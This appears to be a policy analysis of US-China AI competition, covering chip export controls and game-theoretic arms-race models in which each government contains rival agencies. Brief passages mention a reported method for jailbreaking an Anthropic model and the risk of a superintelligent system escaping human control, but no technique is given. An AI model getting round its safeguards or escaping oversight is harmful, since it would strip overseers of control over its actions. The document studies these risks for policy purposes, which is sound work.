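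This is much weaker evidence of a split than Bessent's remarks. It comes mostly from unnamed people, and no report describes one Chinese agency opposing another over the H200. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT all wanted companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, though for different reasons, and no agency is known to have taken the companies' side. The clearest conflict may be within the NDRC, which promotes Chinese chips but also leads the plan to spread AI through the economy. That plan needs more computing power than Chinese chipmakers can yet supply.

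### The June order on Anthropic's model

Export rules can cover AI models as well as chips. In June 2026, according to the Asia Society, the US administration used them to bar "foreign nationals" from Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States, so a ban of this kind could affect a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a hacker in Shanghai.

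Officials feared that foreign adversaries or criminals could "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that Amazon's cloud business had alerted the government to a possible method. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction. The government did not publish its evidence, and the restriction was temporary. In the Cairo Review's view, several agencies took part, probably including the NSA as well as Commerce, and improvised the decision together with the companies.

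Commerce's powers were thus used more strictly against users in allied countries than against Chinese buyers of chips. Officials may see models and chips as different dangers, since a jailbroken model can help an attacker the same day, while a chip is useful only after months of work by skilled engineers. Or Commerce may have supplied the legal authority while other officials made the decision, as the bureau says happened with the November rule on remote access. Nothing public shows who asked for the June order.

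The order also worked against the strategy behind the chip sales. Sacks had defined winning the AI race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A foreign company that loses its American model overnight has a good reason to try a Chinese open model, which Washington cannot switch off. The Asia Society thinks the order may have had this effect.

### Changes in policy and changes in the rival

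The record on chips does not fit well with the idea that each government reacts only to the other's capability. If that were so, each should change its policy only when the other's capability changes.

| Period | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | No new limit on buying it |
| July to October 2025 | Releases the H20 | Summons Nvidia, discourages purchases and checks imports |
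| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allows the H200 case by case | Asks companies about demand but holds back approval |
| July 2026 | Says few H200s have arrived | Reportedly allows limited purchases for training |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Still withholds approval for large imports |

The H20 is the clearest case. The US government treated the chip as too dangerous to sell to China in April 2025 and as acceptable in July. Chinese AI cannot have changed enough in those three months to explain the reversal. American capability also changed little between the spring, when Chinese companies could buy the H20 freely, and the autumn, when Chinese officials were telling them not to.

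The claim is weaker over longer periods. Huawei's chips improved during 2025, and officials gave that as a reason to sell the H200. The decision may therefore have been a reaction to Chinese capability, even though it allowed more sales.

Trade bargaining is the best rival explanation for the policy changes. Under a truce that Trump and Xi reached in 2025, Washington would hold off new technology curbs in exchange for a steady supply of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Lutnick's comment about magnets and his warning about a trade war both fit this explanation. It may even account for the November rule, because American officials had complained that rare earths were arriving too slowly. A unified government can bargain in this way, so the policy changes alone are not evidence of a split.

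China's refusals can also be explained without a split inside its government. A single decision-maker might well avoid relying on American chips after Washington cut off the H20 in April and released it in July. Beijing would then be reacting to the unreliability of American policy rather than to American capability.

Domestic politics explains American behaviour in November better than bargaining does. A government that uses chips as leverage has good reason to look united, but Bessent criticised Commerce on television and Commerce announced that others had written its rule. Bargaining does not explain this disunity, or why Trump reportedly had to approve the same action three times. The rule came three days after Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned, though work on the 132-page text must have begun earlier.

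The November rule is interim, with 60 days for public comment, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If Washington softens the rule in return for more minerals, that will support the bargaining explanation. If it softens the rule without a Chinese concession, domestic lobbying will be the more likely cause, now that Huang is back at Nvidia.

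## Arms race models that treat each state as one actor

In standard arms race models, each state responds to its rival, and events inside the state are represented by a fixed number, if at all. These models cannot easily explain a reversal like Washington's over the H20 chip in 2025, when Chinese AI had hardly changed.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations about the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His work on arms races reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the two equations:

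dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are two states' stocks of arms, and dx/dt is how fast the first state's stock is growing. The term ky makes the first state arm faster when its rival has more arms, and the term ax slows it down because arms are expensive. The constant g is a push to arm that would remain even if the rival had no weapons. *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability* (Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova, 2025) describes k and l as mutual fear, a and b as internal brakes, and g and h as ill will, or as goodwill if they are negative.

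The two states eventually stop building if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the brakes outweigh the fears. Suppose the first state adds one unit of arms. Its rival eventually adds l/b units in response, and the first state then adds k/a units for each of those. Each round of reactions is therefore kl/ab times as large as the one before. The rounds shrink and the race settles down if this ratio is below one, but they grow without limit if it is above one.

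If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, both states settle at an arms level of 2, where fear adds 1, ill will adds 1 and cost subtracts 2. If k and l were 1.5 instead, fear would add 3 at that level, and both states would arm faster and faster.

If g rises to 2 in the first state only, that state settles at about 3.33 and its rival at about 2.67. The rival ends up with a third more arms than before, although its own politics have not changed. The first state gains 1.33 units, of which 1 comes directly from the increase in g and 0.33 from its response to the rival's build-up.

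Richardson thought of g as a grievance against the other country, but the equation works the same way if the pressure comes from inside the state. For example, an armed service might win a budget fight, or companies might persuade officials that safety rules help the enemy. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments give up AI regulation for the sake of the race partly because this suits technology companies, which want less oversight, and politicians, who want a simple story. Then g would measure the strength of a domestic coalition, and it could change when a minister resigns. Martynyuk and colleagues allow for something similar by replacing the constant with a function that depends on public opinion.

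An outsider who sees only the final amounts cannot tell internal pressure from fear. If g stays at 1 in the example and k rises from 0.5 to 0.875, making the first state more afraid of its rival, the two states again settle at 3.33 and 2.67. The difference would appear only if the rival disarmed completely. The frightened state would then fall to 1, but the state under internal pressure would stay at 2. A rival that mistakes internal pressure for fear will therefore overestimate how much the other state will cut back in response to its own restraint.

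Richardson's model makes weaker assumptions about a state than the rational actor model does. He called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They assume that each state follows a steady rule, which could come from a single leader or from agencies that quarrel but reach the same compromise every year.

### Two games with one different number

Game theory also requires each state to rank the possible outcomes and choose accordingly. Most arguments about an AI race use one of two games. In both, each state either races or holds back, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

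| What the states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it yields 1 instead of 0. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Each has little reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because either would gain by breaking it.

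The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them could leave to catch a hare. In this model, a state prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. If holding back is worth 3 when the rival holds back and 0 when it races, and racing is worth 2 and 1 in those cases, the best choice depends on p, the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is more than one half.

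The games differ only in the payoff a state gets by racing alone. An official who expects the first country with superhuman AI to dominate the world would put that payoff above 3, and one who expects such a system to escape control would put it lower. Neither game describes a government that contains both officials until someone settles the question for the whole state, so an analyst who uses either game has to assume that this has happened.

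### A race in which caution costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added a choice about safety to arms race models in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). The players are teams building a powerful AI system, though later writers often treat the teams as states. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level.

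A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 0 if the two are complete enemies, and closer to 1 the friendlier they are.

Suppose one state leads by 0.2 and both know it. If they are complete enemies, the weaker state gets nothing from the leader's safe victory, so it is willing to give up all its precautions. The leader can then keep a safety level of at most 0.2 and still be sure of winning, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If each state values the other's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. The weaker state could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but that victory would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it, while losing to the safer leader is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2.

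More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. Suppose two complete enemies have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both states know both capabilities, the leader can see how close its rival is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. That lead averages one third, which raises the chance of disaster to about 67%.

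In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree on whether openness would help. Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival's progress is the main danger, because it leads governments to miscalculate, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself leads developers to cut corners. The Armstrong model supports Brundage's worry, but it doesn't include war, so it cannot test Kreps's claim about miscalculation.

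The formula for the chance of disaster would be the same no matter who chose the winner's safety level. The result about hostility depends more on the single-actor assumption, because each state must put one value on the other's victory and choose its precautions accordingly. In the United States, where testing is voluntary, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google largely choose their own precautions. Counting them as separate teams may be more accurate, and in this model extra teams usually make a disaster more likely.

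### Recent papers on superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the argument that the United States must build artificial superintelligence (ASI) before China does. ASI means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Katzke and Futerman accept two of the argument's premises: that the first country to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

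They then show how dangerous the race would be if both premises were true. A rival that expected to lose permanently might attack American data centres before the project was finished. The rapid leap in capability needed for the military advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even a controlled ASI would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home.

They conclude from this that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, two states that hold back get 10 each and two that race get 1 each, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Their printed table matches this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is above one in nine, compared with one in two in the earlier stag hunt. They therefore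 think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

Some of the paper's claims would hold even without the assumption that each state is a single actor. A huge data centre is visible from space whichever agency ordered it, and an uncontrolled ASI would threaten the country that built it. The assumption matters much more for the claims that a state would break an agreement only if it believed its rival was doing so, and that two states could build trust by showing each other that they are rational.

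Katzke and Futerman's third danger weakens both claims. They warn that a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A group that expects to gain that advantage may want the race even if it is bad for the state. Katzke and Futerman count this concentration of power as a harm to the state, but some of the people advising on the decision could benefit from it.

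In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would pause work on ASI out of self-interest. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the ASI, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. In their model, whether a state would pause depends most on how much harm losing control would do relative to the value of a safe victory. It also depends on the gap in capability between states, how much more the winner gets than the loser, and how uncertain the race is.

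The paper's formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-take-all race, using the lower of its two settings for uncertainty. A state would pause alongside its rival if losing control were at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It would pause even while its rival raced if losing control were at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if the other did. Below 1.6, both race. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a safe victory, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.8. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up.

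The assumption that a government is united matters when someone uses the thresholds to predict what it will do, because the model has a single figure for how bad losing control would be. The thresholds themselves do not require that assumption. If one American official puts the figure at 1 and another at 3, the first would race against an equal rival and the second would pause if China did, but the formulas do not predict which official will take part in the decision.

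The paper's most optimistic conclusion depends most on the assumption that each state is one actor. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order and the founding of safety institutes in Britain and the United States. These are good evidence that many researchers and voters, and some officials, have become more worried. But Trump revoked the Biden order, and his White House later told the American institute's successor to stop publishing its assessments. Worry can grow in one part of a country without changing the perceived cost that determines the state's choice.

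Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the problem by listing "nested games" among their model's limitations. They give the example of a governing party that tries to win the next election by making short-term decisions that harm the country's long-term interests. Including such games in the model could make a pause more or less likely, depending on whether voters punish the party for racing or for falling behind.

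Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also treat the United States and China as single actors in a security dilemma, where each state's efforts to protect itself frighten the other. Their warnings about losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI mostly do not depend on this assumption, since all three would be disasters no matter who had wanted the race. Their judgement that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence depends on it more, because it requires deciding whether the conduct of the planners, the military or the companies counts as China's.

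### Who was racing whom in the Cold War

Researchers can use decades of Cold War military budgets to test whether states follow their rivals. Graham Allison asked in a 1974 paper who was racing whom. If new weapons come mainly from the plans of laboratories and armed services, two countries may build up their arsenals at the same time without responding much to each other.

Richardson had found support for his own model in the military spending of Europe's two rival alliances, which grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914. Smith points out that internal processes could produce the same growth. Suppose a defence ministry always asks for 10% more than last year's budget, and the legislature always grants 95% of the request. A budget of 100 becomes 104.5 the next year and about 109.2 the year after, although the rule doesn't depend on a rival's spending. If two countries follow such rules, their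 budgets will rise together and look like an arms race.

Ostrom (1977), in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models*, compared the two explanations by using a model of each to forecast American defence spending from 1954 to 1973. One was a Richardson-type model, and the other was a model of organisational politics based on the work of Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky, who studied how agencies and Congress arrive at budgets. Ostrom treated the explanations as rivals that could both be partly true. This is sensible, because a foreign threat might decide whether a budget grows and routine might decide by how much.

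In *Rivals, But No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued against a popular version of the action-reaction story. In that version, American planners always overestimated future Soviet forces, built too much in response and then could not reverse the buildup. By his count, American forecasts in the 1960s predicted too few Soviet missiles more often than too many. This is strong evidence against a race driven by exaggerated fears, but planners could still have been reacting to the Soviet forces they correctly saw.

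*Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) lists budgets, launchers, weapons, explosive power and accuracy as possible measures of an arms race. These need not rise together, since a country can replace many large bombs with fewer, more accurate ones. AI competition is also hard to reduce to one measure, because a government might be ahead in chips, behind in military use and level in the quality of its best model.

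Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of stable equations like Richardson's, which link two countries' military spending or capability over time. India and Pakistan fit such equations better than most pairs of countries. Their spending seemed to follow an action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

In studies of arms races, a country's arms in one year usually predict its arms in the next very well. This is only weak evidence that routine drives arms spending, because warships take years to build and even a perfectly unified state would change slowly. The results also depend on choices such as the exchange rate used to compare two budgets, so a researcher who tries enough versions can often find one that confirms what they already believed. The Cold War evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt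 that states simply follow each other, but it does not show that internal politics explains their budgets better.

### The case for the assumption

Realists in international relations have a general reason for treating states as single actors. Jervis writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that realists start from the premises that no higher authority can prevent states from fighting and that their external environment matters more than what happens inside them. A government that let its agencies pursue conflicting goals while a dangerous rival caught up would suffer for it, and the threat gives its leader a reason to impose order.

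Leaders can overrule their officials when they want to, as Trump's sudden halt to the May executive order and Xi's purge of his generals suggest. A pause on superintelligence would be a far bigger decision than a chip licence, and it is hard to imagine either man leaving it to his agencies. Treating each state as one actor is therefore safer in papers about such a pause than in a study of routine export controls, but it is still not completely safe, because a leader who decides to pause needs agencies to tell him whether the other side has paused too.

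Rivals also respond mainly to what a state builds. Chinese planners deciding how many chips to order need to know how much computing power the United States has, regardless of the arguments that led to it. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. A foreign admiral could predict British shipbuilding fairly well from that rule without knowing who had argued for it in London.

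This defence works less well when the rival has to look ahead. A data centre takes years to build. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A Chinese official who wants to know what Washington will have in 2029 has to guess which American policies will last, so he needs to know who supports them.

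The last argument is that simple models can predict well even when their assumptions are false. Richardson's model uses only three numbers for each state, so it is easy to see when it fails. Researchers can adjust a model with ten agencies until it fits almost any past event, but it may then predict the next one badly. Researchers who model divisions within a state therefore have to show that the extra detail is worth this risk.

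But a model can be simple without treating the state as one decision-maker. The budget rule that turned 100 into 104.5 uses only two numbers, yet it describes a routine between a ministry and a legislature, which may have quite different goals.

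## Arms race models with several actors inside each state

To allow for disagreement inside each state, a race model needs at least two agencies per state and a rule for settling their disputes.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two identical states each have a race-minded agency, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and a safety-minded agency, with those of the stag hunt. Both agencies get 3 if both states hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if only their own state holds back. Racing alone is worth 4 to the race-minded agency but only 2 to the safety-minded one. The race-minded agency therefore always wants to race, while the safety-minded agency wants to hold back if the rival state is at least 50% likely to hold back.

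Suppose the leader of each state acts on a weighted average of the two views. If the safety-minded agency's view gets a weight of 0.6, racing alone is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. This is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither state gains by racing while the other holds back, which makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. But it is fragile, because each leader holds back only if at least 83% sure that the rival will too. If the weight on safety is w, the leader must be at least 1/(2w) sure. When w is below one half, the leader races even if certain that the rival will hold back.

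Now suppose the winner of each dispute gets its way completely, and the safety-minded agency wins with probability 0.6, independently in each state. This resembles the claim that American policy depends on whom the president spoke to last. A safety-minded agency that wins can expect the rival to hold back 60% of the time. That is above its threshold of one half, so it holds back. Both states hold back 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, exactly one races 48% of the time, and both race 16% of the time. If the safety-minded agency wins only 40% of disputes, the rival holds back at most 40% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the safety-minded agency races even when it wins.

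Finally, one agency may have a veto. If the race-minded agency can veto restraint, or can start racing without anyone's permission, the state always races. If the safety-minded agency can veto racing, the state does whatever that agency wants.

| How each state settles disputes | Best outcome that is an equilibrium | Is all-out racing also an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| The leader averages the two views, with a weight of 0.6 on safety | Both always hold back | Yes |
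| The safety-minded agency wins 60% of disputes | Both hold back 36% of the time, one races 48%, both race 16% | Yes |
| The safety-minded agency wins 40% of disputes | Both always race | It is the only equilibrium |
| The race-minded agency can veto restraint | Both always race | It is the only equilibrium |
| The safety-minded agency can veto racing | Both always hold back | Yes |

All-out racing remains possible wherever restraint does, because even a safety-minded agency prefers 1 to 0 if it expects the rival to race.

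The safety-minded agency has 60% of the influence in both of the first two rows. Neither state has to race when the leader averages the agencies' views, but at least one races 64% of the time when the agencies take turns at winning. Even the race-minded agencies then get only 2.2 on average, compared with 3 if both states always held back, but each still races whenever it is in charge.

The two states may also settle disputes in different ways. Suppose the first state averages its agencies' views, again giving safety a weight of 0.6, while the second lets one agency win each time, with a 0.6 chance that the safety agency wins. The first state will hold back only if it is at least 83% sure that its rival will too, but the second holds back at most 60% of the time. Both states therefore race, although the first could have kept to mutual restraint with a rival like itself.

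The example assumes that disputes in one state are independent of those in the other. But a serious AI accident might frighten both governments and strengthen both safety-minded agencies at once. In the extreme case, these agencies always win or lose together. An agency that wins then knows its counterpart has won too, so both can hold back even if they win only 40% of disputes. The two states would hold back together 40% of the time and race together the other 60%.

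### How a few committed racers can start a race

States can end up in an arms race even when almost every government would prefer restraint. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two states that choose at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each state is a single player, and neither knows how costly building would be for the other. That cost can depend on domestic politics, since a leader may benefit from pleasing an important group with new weapons.

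Suppose a state's cost of building weapons is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The state gains 1 if it builds and its rival does not, and loses 12 if only its rival builds. A state whose cost is below 1 builds whatever its rival does, so one state in ten is a committed racer.

A state whose cost of building is 1.5 would like both sides to refrain, but there is a 10% chance that its rival is a committed racer. Refraining therefore has an expected loss of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, while building has an expected loss of only 0.6 (the cost of 1.5 minus an expected gain of 0.9), so the state builds. Every other state with a cost below 2.1 also builds, which raises the chance of facing a builder to 21%. At that risk, states with costs up to 3.3 build too, and the share that builds keeps rising, to 33%, 46%, 61%, 77%, 95% and finally 100%. Every state ends up building, although nine in ten would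 have most preferred that nobody build.

With these numbers, the same thing would happen even if only one state in a thousand were a committed racer, though it would take more steps. The spiral stops if enough states are reluctant to build. If the loss from being caught without the weapons were 6 instead of 12, only 20% of states would build.

Baliga and Sjöström call their general test the multiplier condition. It holds if, for every possible cost c, the share of states with costs no higher than c, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, is at least c. The spiral then continues until both states arm, whatever their costs. The condition fails if low-cost states are rare enough, or if each side has a good idea of the other's cost. The spiral also requires distrust on both sides. If both states knew one state's cost, restraint would usually remain possible when committed racers are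 rare.

The worked example has no such spiral because it has only two kinds of agency. If race-minded agencies seldom win, a safety-minded agency has no reason to fear a long chain of slightly less committed agencies. Real governments can probably take many positions in between, depending on which officials prevail, so the example may make restraint look safer than it is.

Talking can break the chain, even if the messages are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, each state first announces that it is a hawk or a dove. Most states are reluctant to build and truthfully say "dove". The toughest states, including all the committed racers, also say "dove", because they hope to catch the rival without weapons. Fairly tough states say "hawk" because they want above all to do the same as the rival, and sending this message lets them know what to expect.

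If both states say "hawk", neither builds, because each has shown that it is not a committed racer. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the reluctant states hold back and the toughest states build. The fairly tough states would otherwise spread the fear of committed racers to everyone else, but they now say "hawk", so the fear does not spread among the doves. If committed racers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. The remaining risk is a rival like Hitler, who signed a naval agreement in 1935 limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one, with no intention of keeping it.

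### How a hawkish insider can provoke the rival

Public statements can also do harm when they come from someone other than the leader. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) adds a third player to a similar game, an insider in the first state who wants his own state to act hawkishly and the rival to act dovishly. Everyone knows what he wants. Unlike the rival, he knows how reluctant his own leader is to act hawkishly, but he can only speak in public.

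Take the earlier numbers, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 6. Without the insider, each leader acts hawkishly 20% of the time, and both act dovishly 64% of the time. The insider then changes the outcome as follows:

1. He makes an aggressive statement only if his leader is wavering, which here means that the leader's cost lies between about 2.2 and 4. A more hawkish leader needs no push, and a more dovish one would not respond, so in those cases a statement would only provoke the rival.
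2. The rival understands this and takes the statement as a sign that the first state is about to act hawkishly. It does the same in 60% of cases, compared with 20% before.
3. The wavering leader expects that reaction and acts hawkishly to protect himself, so the rival's fear turns out to be right.

The insider also does harm by staying silent, because the rival then learns that the leader is not wavering and must be either firmly dovish or already hawkish. The rival's estimate of the chance that the leader is hawkish rises from 20% to about 26%, which makes the rival slightly more hawkish. Overall, the insider's presence lowers the chance that both leaders act dovishly from 64% to 46% and leaves both worse off, however hawkish they are.

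The result has several limits. The game always has another equilibrium in which everybody ignores the insider. That escape can disappear if the rival's leader gains enough popularity at home by responding firmly. An insider who does not know his own leader's mind may provoke the rival without influencing his leader. A second provocateur on the other side can make peace either more or less likely, because his statements and silences also reveal information.

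The result also requires each side to become more hawkish when it expects the other to be hawkish. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that this happens in a bargaining game if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise each side backs down when it expects the other to be aggressive, and only a dovish insider has influence. For example, he can organise a peace campaign that makes his own state back down and the rival bolder. Officials who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would probably respond to a hawkish rival by becoming more hawkish. Those who think that two hurried projects would almost certainly end in disaster may back down instead.

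The nearest parallel in AI is the claim, now common in the United States, that the two countries are already racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the claim spreads.

The parallel is only partial. In the 2012 model, the rival listens because the insider knows what his leader is inclined to do. A director of national intelligence might know this, but most commentators and company executives do not. Many of them may also sincerely believe that the race has begun, in which case they are not trying to manipulate anyone. Showing that the mechanism operated would require evidence that Chinese planners changed a decision after an American official's statement, and that their reaction, or the fear of it, then influenced the president.

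### Leaders who need support at home

A leader who depends on other people's support may be less free to race, or less free to hold back. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes a model, developed with Lucca, in which citizens judge whether their leader responded well to the other country. A dictator can ignore them. In a full democracy, the leader needs the support of the typical citizen, who wants him to be dovish towards a dovish rival and hawkish towards a hawkish one. In a "limited democracy", he loses power only if he acts dovishly while the rival acts hawkishly.

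Two full democracies are more peaceful towards each other than two dictatorships, but a democratic leader reacts more aggressively than a dictator to a growing threat. Limited democracies are the most hawkish, because their leaders are punished only for looking weak.

The same reasoning applies if the leader needs the support of agencies or legislators instead of citizens. Suppose a leader in the worked example values staying in power at 2. A race-minded leader whose supporters want him to match the rival gets 3 + 2 = 5 if both states hold back, but only 4 if he races alone and loses his post. He is no longer a committed racer, and holds back if he is at least 75% sure that the rival will. A safety-minded leader becomes less willing to hold back if he loses power only when he holds back while the rival races. He then needs to be at least 75% sure that the rival will hold back, up from 50%.

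When members of Congress criticize the Commerce Department over chip sales to China, they punish officials for looking soft, much as in the limited democracy case. Officials would face pressure to match Chinese restraint only if their supporters would also object to the United States racing alone.

### Majorities that go round in circles

With two options, racing or holding back, a majority vote among agencies always produces a clear choice if their number is odd and none abstains. With three options, it may not, a problem the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785.

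As another invented example, suppose three agencies must choose between racing, a joint pause with inspections and a joint pause without inspections. They rank the options as follows.

| Agency | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Race | Pause without inspections | Pause with inspections |
| Foreign ministry | Pause without inspections | Pause with inspections | Race |
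| Intelligence service | Pause with inspections | Race | Pause without inspections |

Each ranking makes sense. The military wants to race and dislikes foreign inspectors in its data centres. The foreign ministry wants any pause, preferably one that is easy to negotiate. The intelligence service accepts a pause it can verify, but prefers racing to a pause that depends on trusting the rival.

The military and the intelligence service prefer racing to a pause without inspections. The military and the foreign ministry prefer a pause without inspections to a pause with inspections. The foreign ministry and the intelligence service prefer a pause with inspections to racing. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the government as a whole has no first choice, even though each agency does.

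The result then depends on the order of the votes. If the agencies first choose between the two kinds of pause, the pause without inspections wins and then loses to racing. If they first choose between racing and a pause without inspections, racing wins and then loses to a pause with inspections. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so an official who controls the agenda can get the result he wants without changing anyone's mind. Another official could reopen the question a month later and reverse the decision. A rival who saw only the decisions might conclude that the government had changed its aims or had been lying.

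An analyst cannot model such a government as a single player, because no single ranking describes its preferences. However, cycles may be uncommon. Three agencies can rank three options in 216 combinations, of which only 12 produce a cycle, or about 6% if all are equally likely. A cycle also cannot occur if the options lie on one line, from strict to lax, and each agency prefers those closer to its favourite. The example does not fit this pattern because inspections are a separate issue from how much AI development to allow. Agencies that disagree about several questions are therefore more likely to produce a cycle than those that differ only in how hawkish they are.

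A leader with a stable ranking of the options can end a cycle by deciding alone. Cycles are therefore most plausible where agencies vote, as on the US committee that maintains the Entity List, or where the leader leaves the choice to them. Even on that committee, a cycle is less likely because members usually have only two options for each company, to list it or not. Trade bargaining explains Washington's reversals over the H20 chip without a cycle, though they resemble one.

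### What players did in simulation games

Role-playing games can show how people behave when they have to negotiate with several parties at once, which formal models cannot. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions, held from September 2020 to July 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of advanced AI.

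The players usually form four teams, which represent the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, and it can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out the results of all the teams' moves together, partly by rolling dice.

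Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns at the same table and planned together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. The American companies often wanted favourable regulation or resources in return for cooperation, and in quite a few games they agreed to develop autonomous weapons on those terms.

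Companies generally told governments that safety was important, then cut corners on it as the race got closer. No team delayed its most advanced system because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop such a system together, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke the agreement in secret.

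American elections also disrupted cooperation. The facilitators held an election every two turns and decided the result with dice, taking account of events in the game. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually badly damaged trust and existing agreements. This resembles the case in the worked example where the agencies take turns at winning, except that here control changes over time.

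The games are a useful source of possibilities but weak evidence of what real governments would do. The paper uses the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper, and who had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Some results partly reflect the rules. The designers deliberately let companies get ahead of governments that did not act early, and facilitators made it harder to nationalise an American company than a Chinese one. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were more comfortable playing Western roles, so the unity of the Chinese teams may show how Westerners imagine China more than how Chinese officials and companies behave.

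Each government was also a single team, so the games did not test splits between agencies. Early, less structured versions included other teams, but those that could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few options and usually made little difference. This gives some support to leaving weak agencies out of a model, but it does not justify leaving out the US Commerce Department, which can stop or allow chip exports, or the Pentagon, which can choose its AI suppliers. A version with two rival agencies in each government would show whether such divisions affect the game.

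### When opening up the state changes the risk

Adding agencies to a model can raise or lower the predicted risk of a race, depending on how the model treated each state as a single actor. If it assumed that each state was committed to racing, adding a safety-minded agency with enough influence lowers the risk. In the worked example, that agency needs at least half of the weight in the leader's decision, victory in at least half of the disputes, or a veto over racing. Restraint then becomes possible, though not guaranteed. It also becomes possible if a race-minded leader needs the support of people who object to racing unilaterally.

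In models where each state instead holds back when it trusts the other, adding agencies usually raises the risk. An agency that favors racing may have a veto or be able to act alone. A hawkish insider may frighten the rival, or a leader may fear being punished for looking weak. Erratic decisions can be enough to raise the risk, even when the safety-minded agency wins most of the time. The risk is greatest when the rival must be very sure that the other state will hold back before it does the same.

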